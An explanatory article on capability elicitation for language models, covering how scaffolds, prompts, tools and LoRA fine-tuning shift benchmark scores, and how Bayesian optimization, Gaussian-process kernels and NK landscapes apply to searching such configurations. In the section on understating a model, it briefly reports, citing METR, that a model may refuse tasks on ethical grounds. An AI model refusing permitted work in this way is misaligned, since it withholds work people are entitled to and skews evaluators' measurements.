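# Smoothness and Surrogate Models in the Search for a Language Model's Best Prompts, Scaffolds, Tools and Fine-Tuning Recipes

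## What does a surrogate model do in a search for a model's best performance?

Capability elicitation is the effort to get an AI model to perform a task as well as it can. It matters a great deal for large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, because their results depend heavily on how people set them up. A configuration is one complete choice of prompt (the wording of the instructions), tools the model can call (such as a command line or a web browser), scaffold (the software around the model that lets it act over many steps) and any fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). To learn the most a model can do, someone has to find a good configuration, and there are usually far more of them than anyone can afford to test.

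A surrogate model is a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts the scores of untested configurations from the scores of tested ones. A search can use these predictions to choose which configuration to test next. Engineers have worked this way since the 1960s, and machine-learning researchers now use the same method, Bayesian optimization, to tune the settings of training runs. The method works only if similar configurations tend to score alike, and whether they do for language models is an open question.

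### Why one test can understate a model

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes techniques such as prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a Python interpreter or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. AISI compares the possible gains to those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computation.

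A test that skips this work measures the model together with any handicaps the set-up imposes. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls such problems "spurious failures" in its elicitation guidelines. For example, the agent's code may accidentally cut off the task instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. Each of these takes little work to fix, but if left unfixed, it can greatly lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability.

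CORE-Bench supplies a good case. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, in which an AI agent has to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The team that runs a public comparison of agents called the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, with its standard scaffold for the benchmark, CORE-Agent. The model scored 42%. An outside researcher then ran the same model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and as the team wrote in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the score rose to 78%. It reached 95% once the team had corrected grading errors by hand. With a third scaffold, a general-purpose agent, HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* shows 33%. HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, allows the same comparison for three other models, with one run behind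 each figure and before any manual regrading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, the scaffold with which Opus 4.5 scored about half what it did with Claude Code. The HAL team was unsure why, but guessed that Anthropic had tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

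Switching scaffolds does not always improve a model's performance. METR (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, with its own default scaffolds, using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It measured the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Neither product beat the defaults. In an older experiment by METR (2024) on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% and OpenAI's fine-tuned release of June 2023 on 30%, both in a very simple scaffold. Better tools, better prompts and a second model to choose among candidate actions then raised the score from 30% to 38%, a gain too small to be statistically significant. Two open-source agents running the same model did noticeably worse than METR's simple one. A competent set-up may therefore be close to the model's best score or reach only half of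 it, and nobody could have told which from the first result alone.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a published claim about a model's ability is a claim about one testing configuration if it leaves out the elicitation. They audited thousands of papers and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off. They also calculate that a test that gets 95% of the available performance on each of nine separate aspects of the set-up gets 63% overall. This assumes that the nine losses are independent, which they call a simplification.

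METR recommends that an evaluator with several fine-tuned versions or scaffolds run them all and use the one that scores highest, or run some of them and justify the choice. An evaluator can test three candidates in an afternoon, but finding the best of a thousand is a search problem.

### A space of 960 configurations

A small invented example shows how fast the number grows. An evaluator wants a model's best score on a set of 100 tasks and can vary four things:

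- Instruction wording: one of 4.
- Tool set: one of 3.
- Scaffold: a single loop, or a planner with 1, 2, 3 or 4 helpers, which makes 5 options.
- Fine-tuning: off, or on with one of 5 learning rates and one of 3 LoRA ranks, which makes 16 options.

In the single loop, the model takes an action, gets the result and repeats. The planner splits the task among helpers, which are further copies of the model. The wordings and tool sets are categorical settings, meaning that their values have no order. The number of helpers is a conditional setting because it exists only if there is a planner. The learning rate and the rank are also conditional, since they exist only if fine-tuning is on.

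LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calls it the leading method of its kind. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, its weight matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. The method introduced in *LoRA* (2021) freezes them and trains a small correction alongside. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, a layer that used to turn its input $x$ into $\theta_0 x$ now produces

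$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the frozen matrix with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, $\theta_A$ has only $r$ rows and $\theta_B$ only $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. It limits how rich the correction can be. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 16, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in the original, or 0.8%. The learning rate is the size of the steps by which training changes those numbers. The two belong together: as Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, point out, practitioners have to tune the learning rate again whenever they change the rank. That is why the example pairs every rate with every rank.

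There are 4 × 3 × 5 × 16 = 960 configurations, and running each on 100 tasks takes 96,000 task runs. Ignoring the conditions and crossing every setting with every other would give 2,880 configurations, two thirds of them duplicates, because rank, for example, has no effect without fine-tuning. The conditions also skew the space toward fine-tuning, which is on in 900 of the 960 configurations, so an evaluator who draws 40 at random will on average get two or three without it.

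*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs over 9 models and 9 benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. At that rate, one configuration costs $184 and the full 96,000 runs cost about $177,000, excluding the fine-tuning itself. Costs vary widely around that average: one complete pass over *CORE-Bench Hard* cost $2 with the cheapest agent and $510 with the most expensive. Suppose the evaluator can afford 40 configurations, which would take 4,000 runs, cost about $7,400 and cover 4% of the space.

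Forty tests are enough to vary one setting at a time. Starting from a default, the evaluator tries the 3 other wordings, the 2 other tool sets, the 4 other scaffolds and the 15 ways to fine-tune, 25 configurations in all, and combines the winners. This finds the best configuration if each setting has the same effect whatever the others are. If the effect of one setting depends on the value of another, which is called an interaction, the winners may work poorly together. *Evolving Excellence* (2025), on the automatic tuning of agents, argues that prompts, tool descriptions, examples and retry rules do interact, and that tuning the prompts alone results in lower performance. Setting everything to its maximum doesn't solve the problem either. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy more often than not in the HAL runs.

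### The search loop

Bayesian optimization spends the 40 tests one after another and lets each result influence the next choice. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, sets out the standard procedure. In the example it runs like this:

1. Test a few configurations spread over the space, often a random draw. Say 10, which uses up a quarter of the budget.
2. Fit the surrogate to the scores so far. For each of the 950 untested configurations it now supplies a predicted score and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.
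3. Turn those two numbers into one with an acquisition function, which rates how useful it would be to test each candidate.
4. Test the candidate with the highest rating, on all 100 tasks.
5. Add the result to the data and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

At the end of the search, the evaluator reports the configuration with either the highest measured score or the highest predicted score. These can be different configurations, because a high measured score is sometimes due to luck.

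The reason to use a surrogate is that step 2 costs almost nothing compared with the $184 for step 4. With 960 configurations, a laptop can rate every candidate. In much larger spaces, finding the top-rated one is itself a hard problem. *Framework and Benchmarks for Combinatorial and Mixed-variable Bayesian Optimization* (Dreczkowski, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2023) explains that this is because unordered options have no gradient to follow. The loop has changed little over the years. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model in charge of the loop and lets it overrule the surrogate's pick or narrow the search partway through, but keeps the surrogate for its uncertainty estimates.

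The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. Let $f^*$ be the best score so far and $f(x)$ the unknown score of a candidate $x$. If the candidate turns out better, the search gains $f(x) - f^*$. If it turns out worse, the search gains nothing, because the old best is still there. Expected improvement is the average gain over everything the surrogate considers possible:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x) - f^*,\, 0)\big].$$

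When the prediction is a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, the average has an exact formula, which *Regret Bounds for Expected Improvement Algorithms in Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2022) derives:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu(x) - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x) - f^*}{\sigma(x)}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\varphi$ is its density at $z$. The rating rises with the predicted score and also with the uncertainty, so a candidate can earn a test by looking good or by being unknown. (Anyone who copies the formula from Frazier's text of July 2018 should check it first. As printed there it gives a candidate that is certain to beat the old best by a wide margin a rating near zero.)

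Other acquisition functions strike the balance differently. Probability of improvement ignores the size of the gain. A confidence bound adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted score. The knowledge gradient measures how much a test is expected to raise the highest predicted score anywhere in the space, and Frazier finds it a much better choice than expected improvement when scores are noisy. Standard expected improvement treats each measured score as exact, but a score from 100 tasks is noisy.

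### What the Gaussian process computes

The surrogate in most Bayesian optimization is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of any set of configurations as jointly normal. Before the first test the evaluator has to specify two things. One is the mean $m(x)$, the score to expect of a configuration in the absence of data, usually the same for all. The other is the kernel $k(x, x')$, a function that says how strongly the scores of two configurations vary together. After tests of configurations $X$ with scores $y$, the prediction for a new configuration $x$ (statisticians call it the posterior) has the following mean and variance, in the notation of *Beyond Objective-Based Improvement* (2026):

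$$\mu(x) = m(x) + k(x, X)\,K^{-1}\,(y - m(X))$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x, x) - k(x, X)\,K^{-1}\,k(X, x)$$

with $K = k(X, X) + \sigma_n^2 I$, where $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise and $I$ the identity matrix.

The predicted score starts at the average. Each tested configuration raises or lowers it according to how far its own score lay above or below the average, and the effect is stronger the higher the kernel value between that configuration and the new one. The factor $K^{-1}$ keeps near-identical tests from counting twice and weakens every effect when the measurements are noisy. The variance starts at its value before any test and shrinks by the amount that the tested configurations explain. The scores $y$ do not appear in the variance formula, so with the kernel fixed, the uncertainty depends only on which configurations the evaluator tested, and surprising scores do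 not increase it.

One observation is enough to see the formulas at work. Measure scores on a standardized scale, where 0 is the average configuration and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and leave out the noise. One test has come back with a score of 1. A second configuration, still untested, has a correlation of 0.75 with it. All the matrices shrink to single numbers, and

$$\mu = 0.75 \times 1 = 0.75, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{1 - 0.75^2} \approx 0.66.$$

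If the average configuration solves 40% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the first one tested solves 50%, then a second configuration whose score has a correlation of 0.75 with the first is predicted to solve 47.5%, with a 95% range of about 35% to 60%. That range is wide, even though most people would call a correlation of 0.75 strong. Testing a third configuration that also solves 50%, and has a correlation of 0.75 with both, would raise the prediction to 48.6% and lower its standard deviation from 6.6 points to 6.

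Now the acquisition function can choose. With 1 as the best score so far, candidates at different correlations with the tested configuration rate as follows:

| Correlation with the tested configuration | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The search next tests a configuration fairly similar to the good one. A near copy would score about the same, so it offers little improvement, and an unrelated configuration would probably be only average. If the first test had scored −1 instead, the unrelated configuration would have an expected improvement of 1.08, against 0.41 for the candidate at correlation 0.75, and the search would move away from the first configuration.

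Every other figure in that table is calculated from the correlations in the first column. If the true correlation between the tested configuration and the candidate listed at 0.75 is close to zero, the tested configuration's score gives almost no information about the candidate's. The candidate's expected score is then about average, its standard deviation should have been about 1 instead of 0.66, and the search has spent $184 on a choice that was no better informed than a random one.

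The first column comes from the kernel. Learning rates lie on a line, so the evaluator can plausibly assume that neighbouring rates behave alike, but the four instruction wordings have no such order. The simplest kernel for unordered options counts matching settings, and it gives the number used here. Two configurations with the same tools, scaffold and fine-tuning but different wordings agree on three settings out of four, so their correlation is 0.75 if all four settings carry equal weight. Software can adjust the weights to fit the scores, but ten tests give it only 45 pairs to learn from, and the evaluator still had to choose to count matches. The real correlation between a model's scores under two wordings of the same instruction depends on the model and the tasks, and only tests can establish whether it is near 0.75.

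## Why does the search depend on smoothness, and what does smoothness mean for discrete choices?

If the scores of similar configurations were uncorrelated, a surrogate would be useless, and so would every other way of choosing what to test next. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a general result of this kind in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Any search method meant to beat random choice must therefore assume something about how the scores are arranged.

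### No free lunch

The theorem concerns a finite set of configurations and a finite set of possible scores. The invented example has 960 configurations, each scoring a whole number from 0 to 100, so there are $101^{960}$ ways to assign scores to configurations. The evaluator faces one of these assignments without knowing which. Wolpert and Macready averaged over all the assignments with equal weight and found that any two search methods, including random choice, have the same average performance after the same number of tests. This is true for any measure of performance that depends only on the scores seen, such as the highest score found. Repeated tests of the same configuration don't count toward the number of tests.

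When nothing links the scores of different configurations, testing one gives no information about the others. Suppose configurations A, B and C can each pass or fail, which makes eight equally likely assignments. If A passes, four assignments remain, and B passes in two of them and C in two, so there is no reason to prefer B or C for the next test. The same argument applies at every later step of any search. So if one of 960 configurations is the best and their scores are unlinked, 40 tests find it with probability 40/960, about 4%, however the evaluator picks them.

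Knowing the list of scores in advance doesn't help either, if the evaluator doesn't know which configuration has which score. Wolpert and Macready point out that the result still holds when the list of scores is fixed and only their assignment to configurations varies. An evaluator who knew that exactly 48 configurations score above 80% would still not know which ones to test.

Real problems, however, are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that all methods tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains one assignment of scores, it also contains every reshuffling of those scores among the configurations. Such sets are rare. By the formula in their *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, only 511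 of about $10^{77}$ possible sets qualify for three on-off settings and a pass-or-fail score.

That count is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody draws problems by picking sets at random, but Igel and Toussaint also give a better argument. Suppose neighbouring configurations never differ by the full range of scores. Some reshuffling of the scores would put the best configuration next to the worst and break this rule, so the set of problems that obey it is not closed under permutation, and search methods no longer all perform equally well on average. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) adds that, under certain circumstances, a tendency for neighbours to have similar scores is enough for searching near good configurations to beat blind search.

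Still, the evaluator has to know what the structure is. Wolpert and Macready stress that structure alone doesn't justify any particular method, because a method that assumes the wrong structure can do worse than random choice.

### Three ways to assume that similar configurations score alike

Suppose two configurations differ in one setting, and one scores 10 points above the average while the other scores 10 points below it. The standard deviation of scores across the whole space is 10 points. The three usual versions of the smoothness assumption treat this pair differently.

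A Lipschitz bound is a hard limit on how fast scores can change:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\, d(x, x'),$$

where $d$ is a distance between configurations and $L$ a constant. If $L$ is 15 points per changed setting, the pair cannot exist. The trouble is that $L$ has to cover the steepest change anywhere. In the CORE-Bench comparison, a new scaffold took Claude Opus 4.5 from 42% to 78%, so $L$ for that model is at least 36 points per changed setting. A configuration that scores 42% then limits its neighbours to 78%, and configurations two changes away to 114%, which is no limit at all.

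A bounded norm in the kernel's function space (the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS) works more like a budget. Put the scores of all configurations, measured from the average, into one long vector $f$, and let $K$ hold the kernel value of every pair. If $K$ has an inverse, the squared norm is

$$\|f\|_k^2 = f^\top K^{-1} f,$$

and the assumption is that this number is at most some $B$. If the kernel gives the two configurations a correlation of 0.75, and they are the only two there are, the pair above has a squared norm of 8. Had both scored 10 points above average, it would be 1.14. A kernel that treats the two as unrelated gives 2 in both cases. An abrupt change is therefore possible, but it uses up much of the budget, and a function with many of them needs a large $B$. On a finite set of configurations the norm is always finite when $K$ has an inverse, so everything depends on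 how large $B$ is.

The third version, used in the search loop, treats the scores as a random draw in which correlation falls with distance. It allows a gap of any size between two scores, but makes large gaps between nearby configurations unlikely. With a correlation of 0.75, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{2(1 - 0.75)} \approx 7.1$ points, so about one pair in 200 differs by 20 points or more. A search can work despite such gaps if they are as rare as the kernel implies.

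The second and third versions use the same kernel but make different assumptions, as *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) explains. On a continuous space, a function drawn at random from a Gaussian process is almost certainly too rough to have a finite norm under that process's own kernel. On a finite space, the draw does have a finite norm, but the squared norm equals the number of configurations on average (960 in the example), so a bound that allowed typical draws would be very loose.

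### What the regret bounds guarantee

Srinivas and colleagues were the first to prove how fast a search with common kernels approaches the best score. Their acquisition function, GP-UCB, is a confidence bound that adds $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations to each predicted score, where $\beta_t$ grows slowly with the number of tests $t$. The regret of one test is the gap between the best score in the space and the true score of the configuration tested, and the cumulative regret $R_T$ is the sum of these gaps over $T$ tests. If the average regret $R_T/T$ falls to zero, the true score of the best configuration tested so far approaches the best score in the space, because that configuration's regret is no larger than the average.

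For a finite set $D$ of configurations, they proved that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$R_T \le \sqrt{C_1\, T\, \beta_T\, \gamma_T}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1 + \sigma_n^{-2})}, \qquad \beta_T = 2\log\frac{|D|\,T^2\pi^2}{6\delta}.$$

The bound holds when the scores are a draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel the evaluator knows, no configuration's variance exceeds 1, and the noise is normal with known variance $\sigma_n^2$. The information gain, $\gamma_T$, is the most that any $T$ tests could reveal about all the scores. When configurations are strongly correlated, later tests largely repeat what earlier ones revealed, so $\gamma_T$ grows slowly and the average regret shrinks. When they are unrelated, each test gives information about only one configuration, so $\gamma_T$ grows in proportion to $T$ until the tests have covered the whole space, and the bound on average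 regret starts to fall only after that.

Regret grows more slowly when the kernel is smoother. With only a Lipschitz bound in $d$ dimensions, regret grows at least as fast as $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, so in four dimensions an evaluator needs 64 times as many tests to halve the average regret. With the squared exponential kernel, a common choice that assumes very smooth functions, the evaluator needs about four times as many, ignoring logarithmic factors.

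The theorem shows that smoothness helps in long searches, but it guarantees nothing useful to someone with $7,400 to spend. With 40 tests, 960 configurations and $\delta = 0.1$, $\beta_T$ is about 34. When the model solves 40% of tasks, a score from 100 tasks has a noise of about 4.9 points, which is 0.49 of the standard deviation across configurations. The bound on average regret is then 11.7 standard deviations if the configurations are unrelated. It is still 3.3 if they are all perfectly correlated, which gives the smallest $\gamma_T$ any kernel can have. Random testing of unrelated configurations would have an average regret of about 3.2 standard deviations, because the best of 960 typically lies that far above the average.

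Srinivas and colleagues proved a similar result under the bounded-norm assumption. It holds for every function within the budget $B$, and the noise must be bounded with zero mean but need not be normal. The multiplier is much larger, $\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$. A poorly chosen kernel makes $B$ large, which weakens the guarantee.

GP-UCB does better in practice than its constants suggest. Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing $\beta_t$ by five, and on temperature and traffic data the algorithm did about as well as expected improvement. But in those tests they computed the kernel from two thirds of the sensor readings and searched the remaining third. An evaluator with a new model has no earlier scores to compute a kernel from.

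### A discrete space has no distance until someone chooses one

Two temperature sensors in a building have a physical distance between them, but we have to choose how to measure the distance between two instruction wordings. Ochoa, Verel and colleagues (2014), in *Local Optima Networks*, define a fitness landscape as a set of candidates, a function that scores each one, and a rule for which candidates are neighbours. Changing the rule therefore changes the landscape, even though every candidate keeps the same score.

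The simplest distance to use is the Hamming distance, which counts the settings on which two configurations differ. Igel and Toussaint mention that it is plainly the wrong choice for whole numbers stored as strings of bits. In four bits, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so the two numbers are adjacent on the number line but as far apart as possible in Hamming distance. A score that rises steadily with the number is smooth along the number line but jumps about under Hamming distance.

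For prompts, the main alternative is a distance between embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, trained so that texts with related meanings get nearby lists. Here are three instruction wordings, with invented scores and invented embedding distances:

- A: "Solve the task step by step" (50%)
- B: "Work through it in small stages" (48%)
- C: "Solve the task in one step" (30%)

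| Pair | Changed settings | Changed words | Embedding distance | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 20 |
| B and C | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 18 |

The smallest Lipschitz constant that fits each column limits how far B's score can be from A's. When distance is the number of changed settings, the constant is 20 points per setting, so B can score anywhere from 30% to 70%. When distance is the number of changed words, the constant is 10 points per word. A and B share no words in the same position, so B's score can differ from A's by up to 60 points, which excludes nothing. With the embedding distance, the constant is about 33 points per unit, so B must score between roughly 47% and 53%. The scores are the same in all three columns, but only the embedding distance makes them smooth enough to be useful.

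The example assumes that the embedding model separates A from C. A real one might put them close together, since they share most of their words and their topic. A change of separator or output format might also barely change the embedding but greatly change the language model's performance. The evaluator has to measure scores to find out whether embedding distance suits real prompts, but has to choose the distance before seeing those scores. Defining the distance between two configurations as the difference between their scores would make any set of scores perfectly smooth, but the evaluator would have to test every configuration first.

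### Interactions in a space of ten switches

The NK model allows an exact calculation of what happens between perfect smoothness and none. Stuart Kauffman and colleagues introduced it in the late 1980s to study evolution when genes affect one another. $N$ is the number of genes, or here of settings with two values each, and $K$ is the number of other settings that influence what each one contributes. The score is the average of the contributions:

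$$f(x) = \frac{c_1(x) + c_2(x) + \dots + c_N(x)}{N}.$$

The contribution $c_i(x)$ depends on setting $i$ and the $K$ settings that influence it. It is a separate random number for each combination of values of these $K + 1$ settings.

Take $N = 10$ on-off settings, such as whether the model has a Python interpreter or must write a plan first, which makes 1,024 configurations. Flip one switch. The contribution of that setting gets a new random number, and so do the contributions of the $K$ settings that it influences. The other $N - K - 1$ stay as they were, so the correlation between two neighbours is

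$$\rho = \frac{N - K - 1}{N} = 1 - \frac{K+1}{N}.$$

That is 0.9 at $K = 0$ and 0 at $K = 9$. The following table extends the calculation to configurations two and three switches apart. It averages over which switches change and assumes each setting interacts with the next $K$ settings in a ring.

| K | Correlation, 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | Coefficients that fix all 1,024 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
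| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 41 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 161 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 |

The table includes the last column because $K$ measures interaction. Buzas and Dinitz (2021) proved in *An analysis of NK landscapes* that every such landscape is a linear model with interaction terms. At $K = 0$ the model has only an average and one effect per switch, so if scores are noise-free, testing a default and its ten neighbours is enough to identify the best configuration. At $K = 1$ the model also has pairwise terms, and at $K = 2$ it has terms for three switches at a time. At $K = 9$ it has as many coefficients as there are configurations, so fitting it requires testing every configuration.

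The number of local optima, configurations that beat all their neighbours, also rises with $K$. At $K = 0$ there is one. At $K = 9$ the scores are independent, so a configuration has one chance in 11 of beating all ten of its neighbours, and the expected number of local optima is $2^{10}/11 \approx 93$. A search that always moves to a better neighbour would stop at one of these, and only one of them is the best. Ochoa and colleagues counted local optima by listing every configuration of landscapes with $N = 18$, using 30 landscapes for each $K$. They found an average of 43 at $K = 2$, where neighbours still have a correlation of 0.83, then 1,669 at $K = 8$ and 13,801 at $K = 17$. At every $K$, more starting points tended to lead to the higher optima.

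Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, studied very large $N$ with $K$ growing in proportion. The highest score approaches the same limit whatever the proportion, so ruggedness doesn't lower it. They also proved that the number of near-best configurations grows exponentially with $N$, and that many of these differ from one another in about half their settings. This helps an evaluator who only wants to know the best score, not which configuration achieves it. But when scores are close enough to the highest, no path of small changes leads from one near-best configuration to another without a drop in score. These results describe the limit of large $N$, so they don't establish whether anything similar holds with four or ten settings.

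Their paper also gives the kernel that suits such a landscape. If the random contributions are normally distributed, the scores are a Gaussian process, and the correlation between two configurations is the share of contributions for which they agree on all $K + 1$ inputs. At $K = 0$ this is the share of matching settings, the kernel that gave the 0.75 in the search example. That kernel assumes settings don't interact, because every function in its space is a sum of one term per setting. If any two settings do interact, no finite bound $B$ holds for the scores.

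The mistake can make the surrogate greatly underestimate its error. Suppose the true $K$ is 4 but the surrogate only counts matching settings. After one noise-free test, it predicts a neighbour's score with a stated standard deviation of 0.44, where 1 is the standard deviation across all configurations. The actual error has a standard deviation of 0.95, hardly better than guessing the average. With 1,000 settings and $K = 500$, the scores of two configurations that agree on 99.9% of their settings can have a correlation of only 0.5.

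### Rugged landscapes in biology

Biologists have measured real landscapes of this kind by making every variant of a short stretch of DNA, RNA or protein and recording how well each one works. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025) collects 155 complete landscapes with 2.2 million variants in all. The GraphFLA software calculates 20 features of each landscape, including the share of local optima and the frequency of several kinds of interaction. The paper then tests how well Evo2, a large model trained on 9.3 trillion DNA base pairs, predicts the ranking of the variants. For half of the features, the correlation with prediction quality had an absolute value above 0.6. Evo2 did worse on landscapes that were more rugged and had more interactions, and the results were similar after controlling for landscape size.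 On a further 5,016 landscapes, which record how strongly proteins bind to each possible sequence of eight DNA letters, Evo2 could hardly rank the sequences where local optima and strong interactions were both common.

Evo2 is a poor stand-in for a surrogate, though, because it predicts from the sequence alone, without any measured scores from the landscape. Kermut, a kernel-based model trained on measured scores, is a closer match. On protein data, Kermut also did best on the easier landscapes. Models without such training beat it only on the easiest ones, and its lead grew as the landscapes became harder. In one case the gap in rank correlation was 0.53. So measured scores help most where general knowledge fails, although they don't make a rugged landscape easy to predict.

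The closest comparison to an evaluator's search is an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who tested ways of finding the best variant on 20 protein landscapes of 8,000 or 160,000 variants. A plain greedy walk found variants close to the best on smooth landscapes but did poorly on rugged ones. Methods that fit a model to the results so far and use it to pick the next variants also did worse as interactions became more frequent, but their performance dropped less. This pattern across 20 landscapes doesn't prove that ruggedness is the cause. Noise could explain part of it, since noisy measurements make a landscape look rugged and are also harder to predict. Huang and colleagues found their landscape features fairly stable when they added noise of up to 0.2 standard deviations to an artificial landscape, but an evaluator who scores each configuration on 100 tasks has more than twice that much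 noise.

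## How does a Gaussian process compare configurations with categorical and conditional settings?

A Gaussian process needs a kernel value for every pair of configurations, including pairs that differ in wording and pairs in which only one has a learning rate. Researchers have proposed more than twenty kernels for unordered options and several for settings that exist only under a condition. Each kernel makes an assumption about which configurations get similar scores, and a few tests in the example of 960 configurations are enough to reveal it.

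Suppose to begin with that all four settings in that example are unordered, and that fine-tuning is a single setting with 16 options.

### One-hot encoding

The simplest way to use an ordinary kernel on unordered options is one-hot encoding, which turns each option into a row of zeros with a single one. Wording A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), wording B becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and the four settings together take up 4 + 3 + 5 + 16 = 28 columns. Carpintero Perez, Da Veiga and Garnier (2025), in *A reproducible comparative study of categorical kernels for Gaussian process regression*, work out what the squared exponential kernel gives for such rows. For two options $z$ and $z'$ of the same setting,

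$$k(z, z') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z = z' \\ \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_z^{-2} + \theta_{z'}^{-2})\big) & \text{if } z \neq z' \end{cases}$$

where $\theta_z$ is a length scale that the software fits for each option. A large $\theta_z$ means that option $z$ scores much like the others.

One-hot encoding can't describe four wordings that form two pairs, alike within each pair and different across pairs. Each option $z$ has a factor $r_z = e^{-1/(2\theta_z^2)}$, which can't exceed 1, and the correlation between two different options is the product of their factors. If wordings A and B have a correlation of 0.9, both their factors are at least 0.9. If C and D also have a correlation of 0.9, the same holds for their factors, so the correlation between A and C is at least 0.81.

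The encoding also makes it harder to choose the next test. Software that searches 28 continuous columns for the highest acquisition value can end up at a point like (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any wording. Ru, Alvi and colleagues (2020) add in *Bayesian Optimisation over Multiple Continuous and Categorical Inputs* that the acquisition function over these columns has many flat regions, where there is no slope for the search to follow. An evaluator with only 960 candidates can avoid these problems by computing the acquisition value of every one.

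### Counting matches

The overlap kernel works on the options directly. For $d$ settings,

$$k(x, x') = \frac{\sigma}{d} \sum_{p=1}^{d} \lambda_p\, \delta(x_p, x'_p),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the two configurations have the same option for setting $p$ and 0 otherwise, $\lambda_p$ is the weight of that setting and $\sigma$ sets the overall variance. With $\sigma$ and all the weights equal to 1, two configurations that differ only in wording get the 3/4 of the search example. If the software fits a weight of 2 for the scaffold and 2/3 for each of the other three settings, a change of scaffold lowers the correlation to 0.5 and a change of wording lowers it only to 0.83.

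The kernel rules out interactions, because it makes every score a sum of one term per setting:

$$f(x) = g_1(\text{wording}) + g_2(\text{tools}) + g_3(\text{scaffold}) + g_4(\text{fine-tuning}).$$

Suppose an average configuration scores 40%, and so does the default. Changing only the wording gives 50%, and changing only the tools gives 48%. Without a noise term, the overlap kernel predicts that making both changes gives 50 + 48 − 40 = 58%, with a standard deviation of zero. If the true score is 45%, because the new wording tells the model to use a tool that the new set lacks, no choice of weights can fit that score. Software that also fits a noise level would treat the 13-point gap as measurement noise.

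The transformed overlap kernel allows interactions. Wan, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Think Global and Act Local*, define it by taking the exponential of the weighted count:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \ell_i\, \delta(x_i, x'_i)\Big).$$

Dividing by the value that a configuration has with itself turns this into a correlation. Every setting on which the two configurations differ then multiplies the correlation by $e^{-\ell_i/d}$. If all the $\ell_i$ are 1.15, that factor is 0.75 in the example, and the two kernels compare like this:

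| Settings that differ | Overlap | Transformed overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
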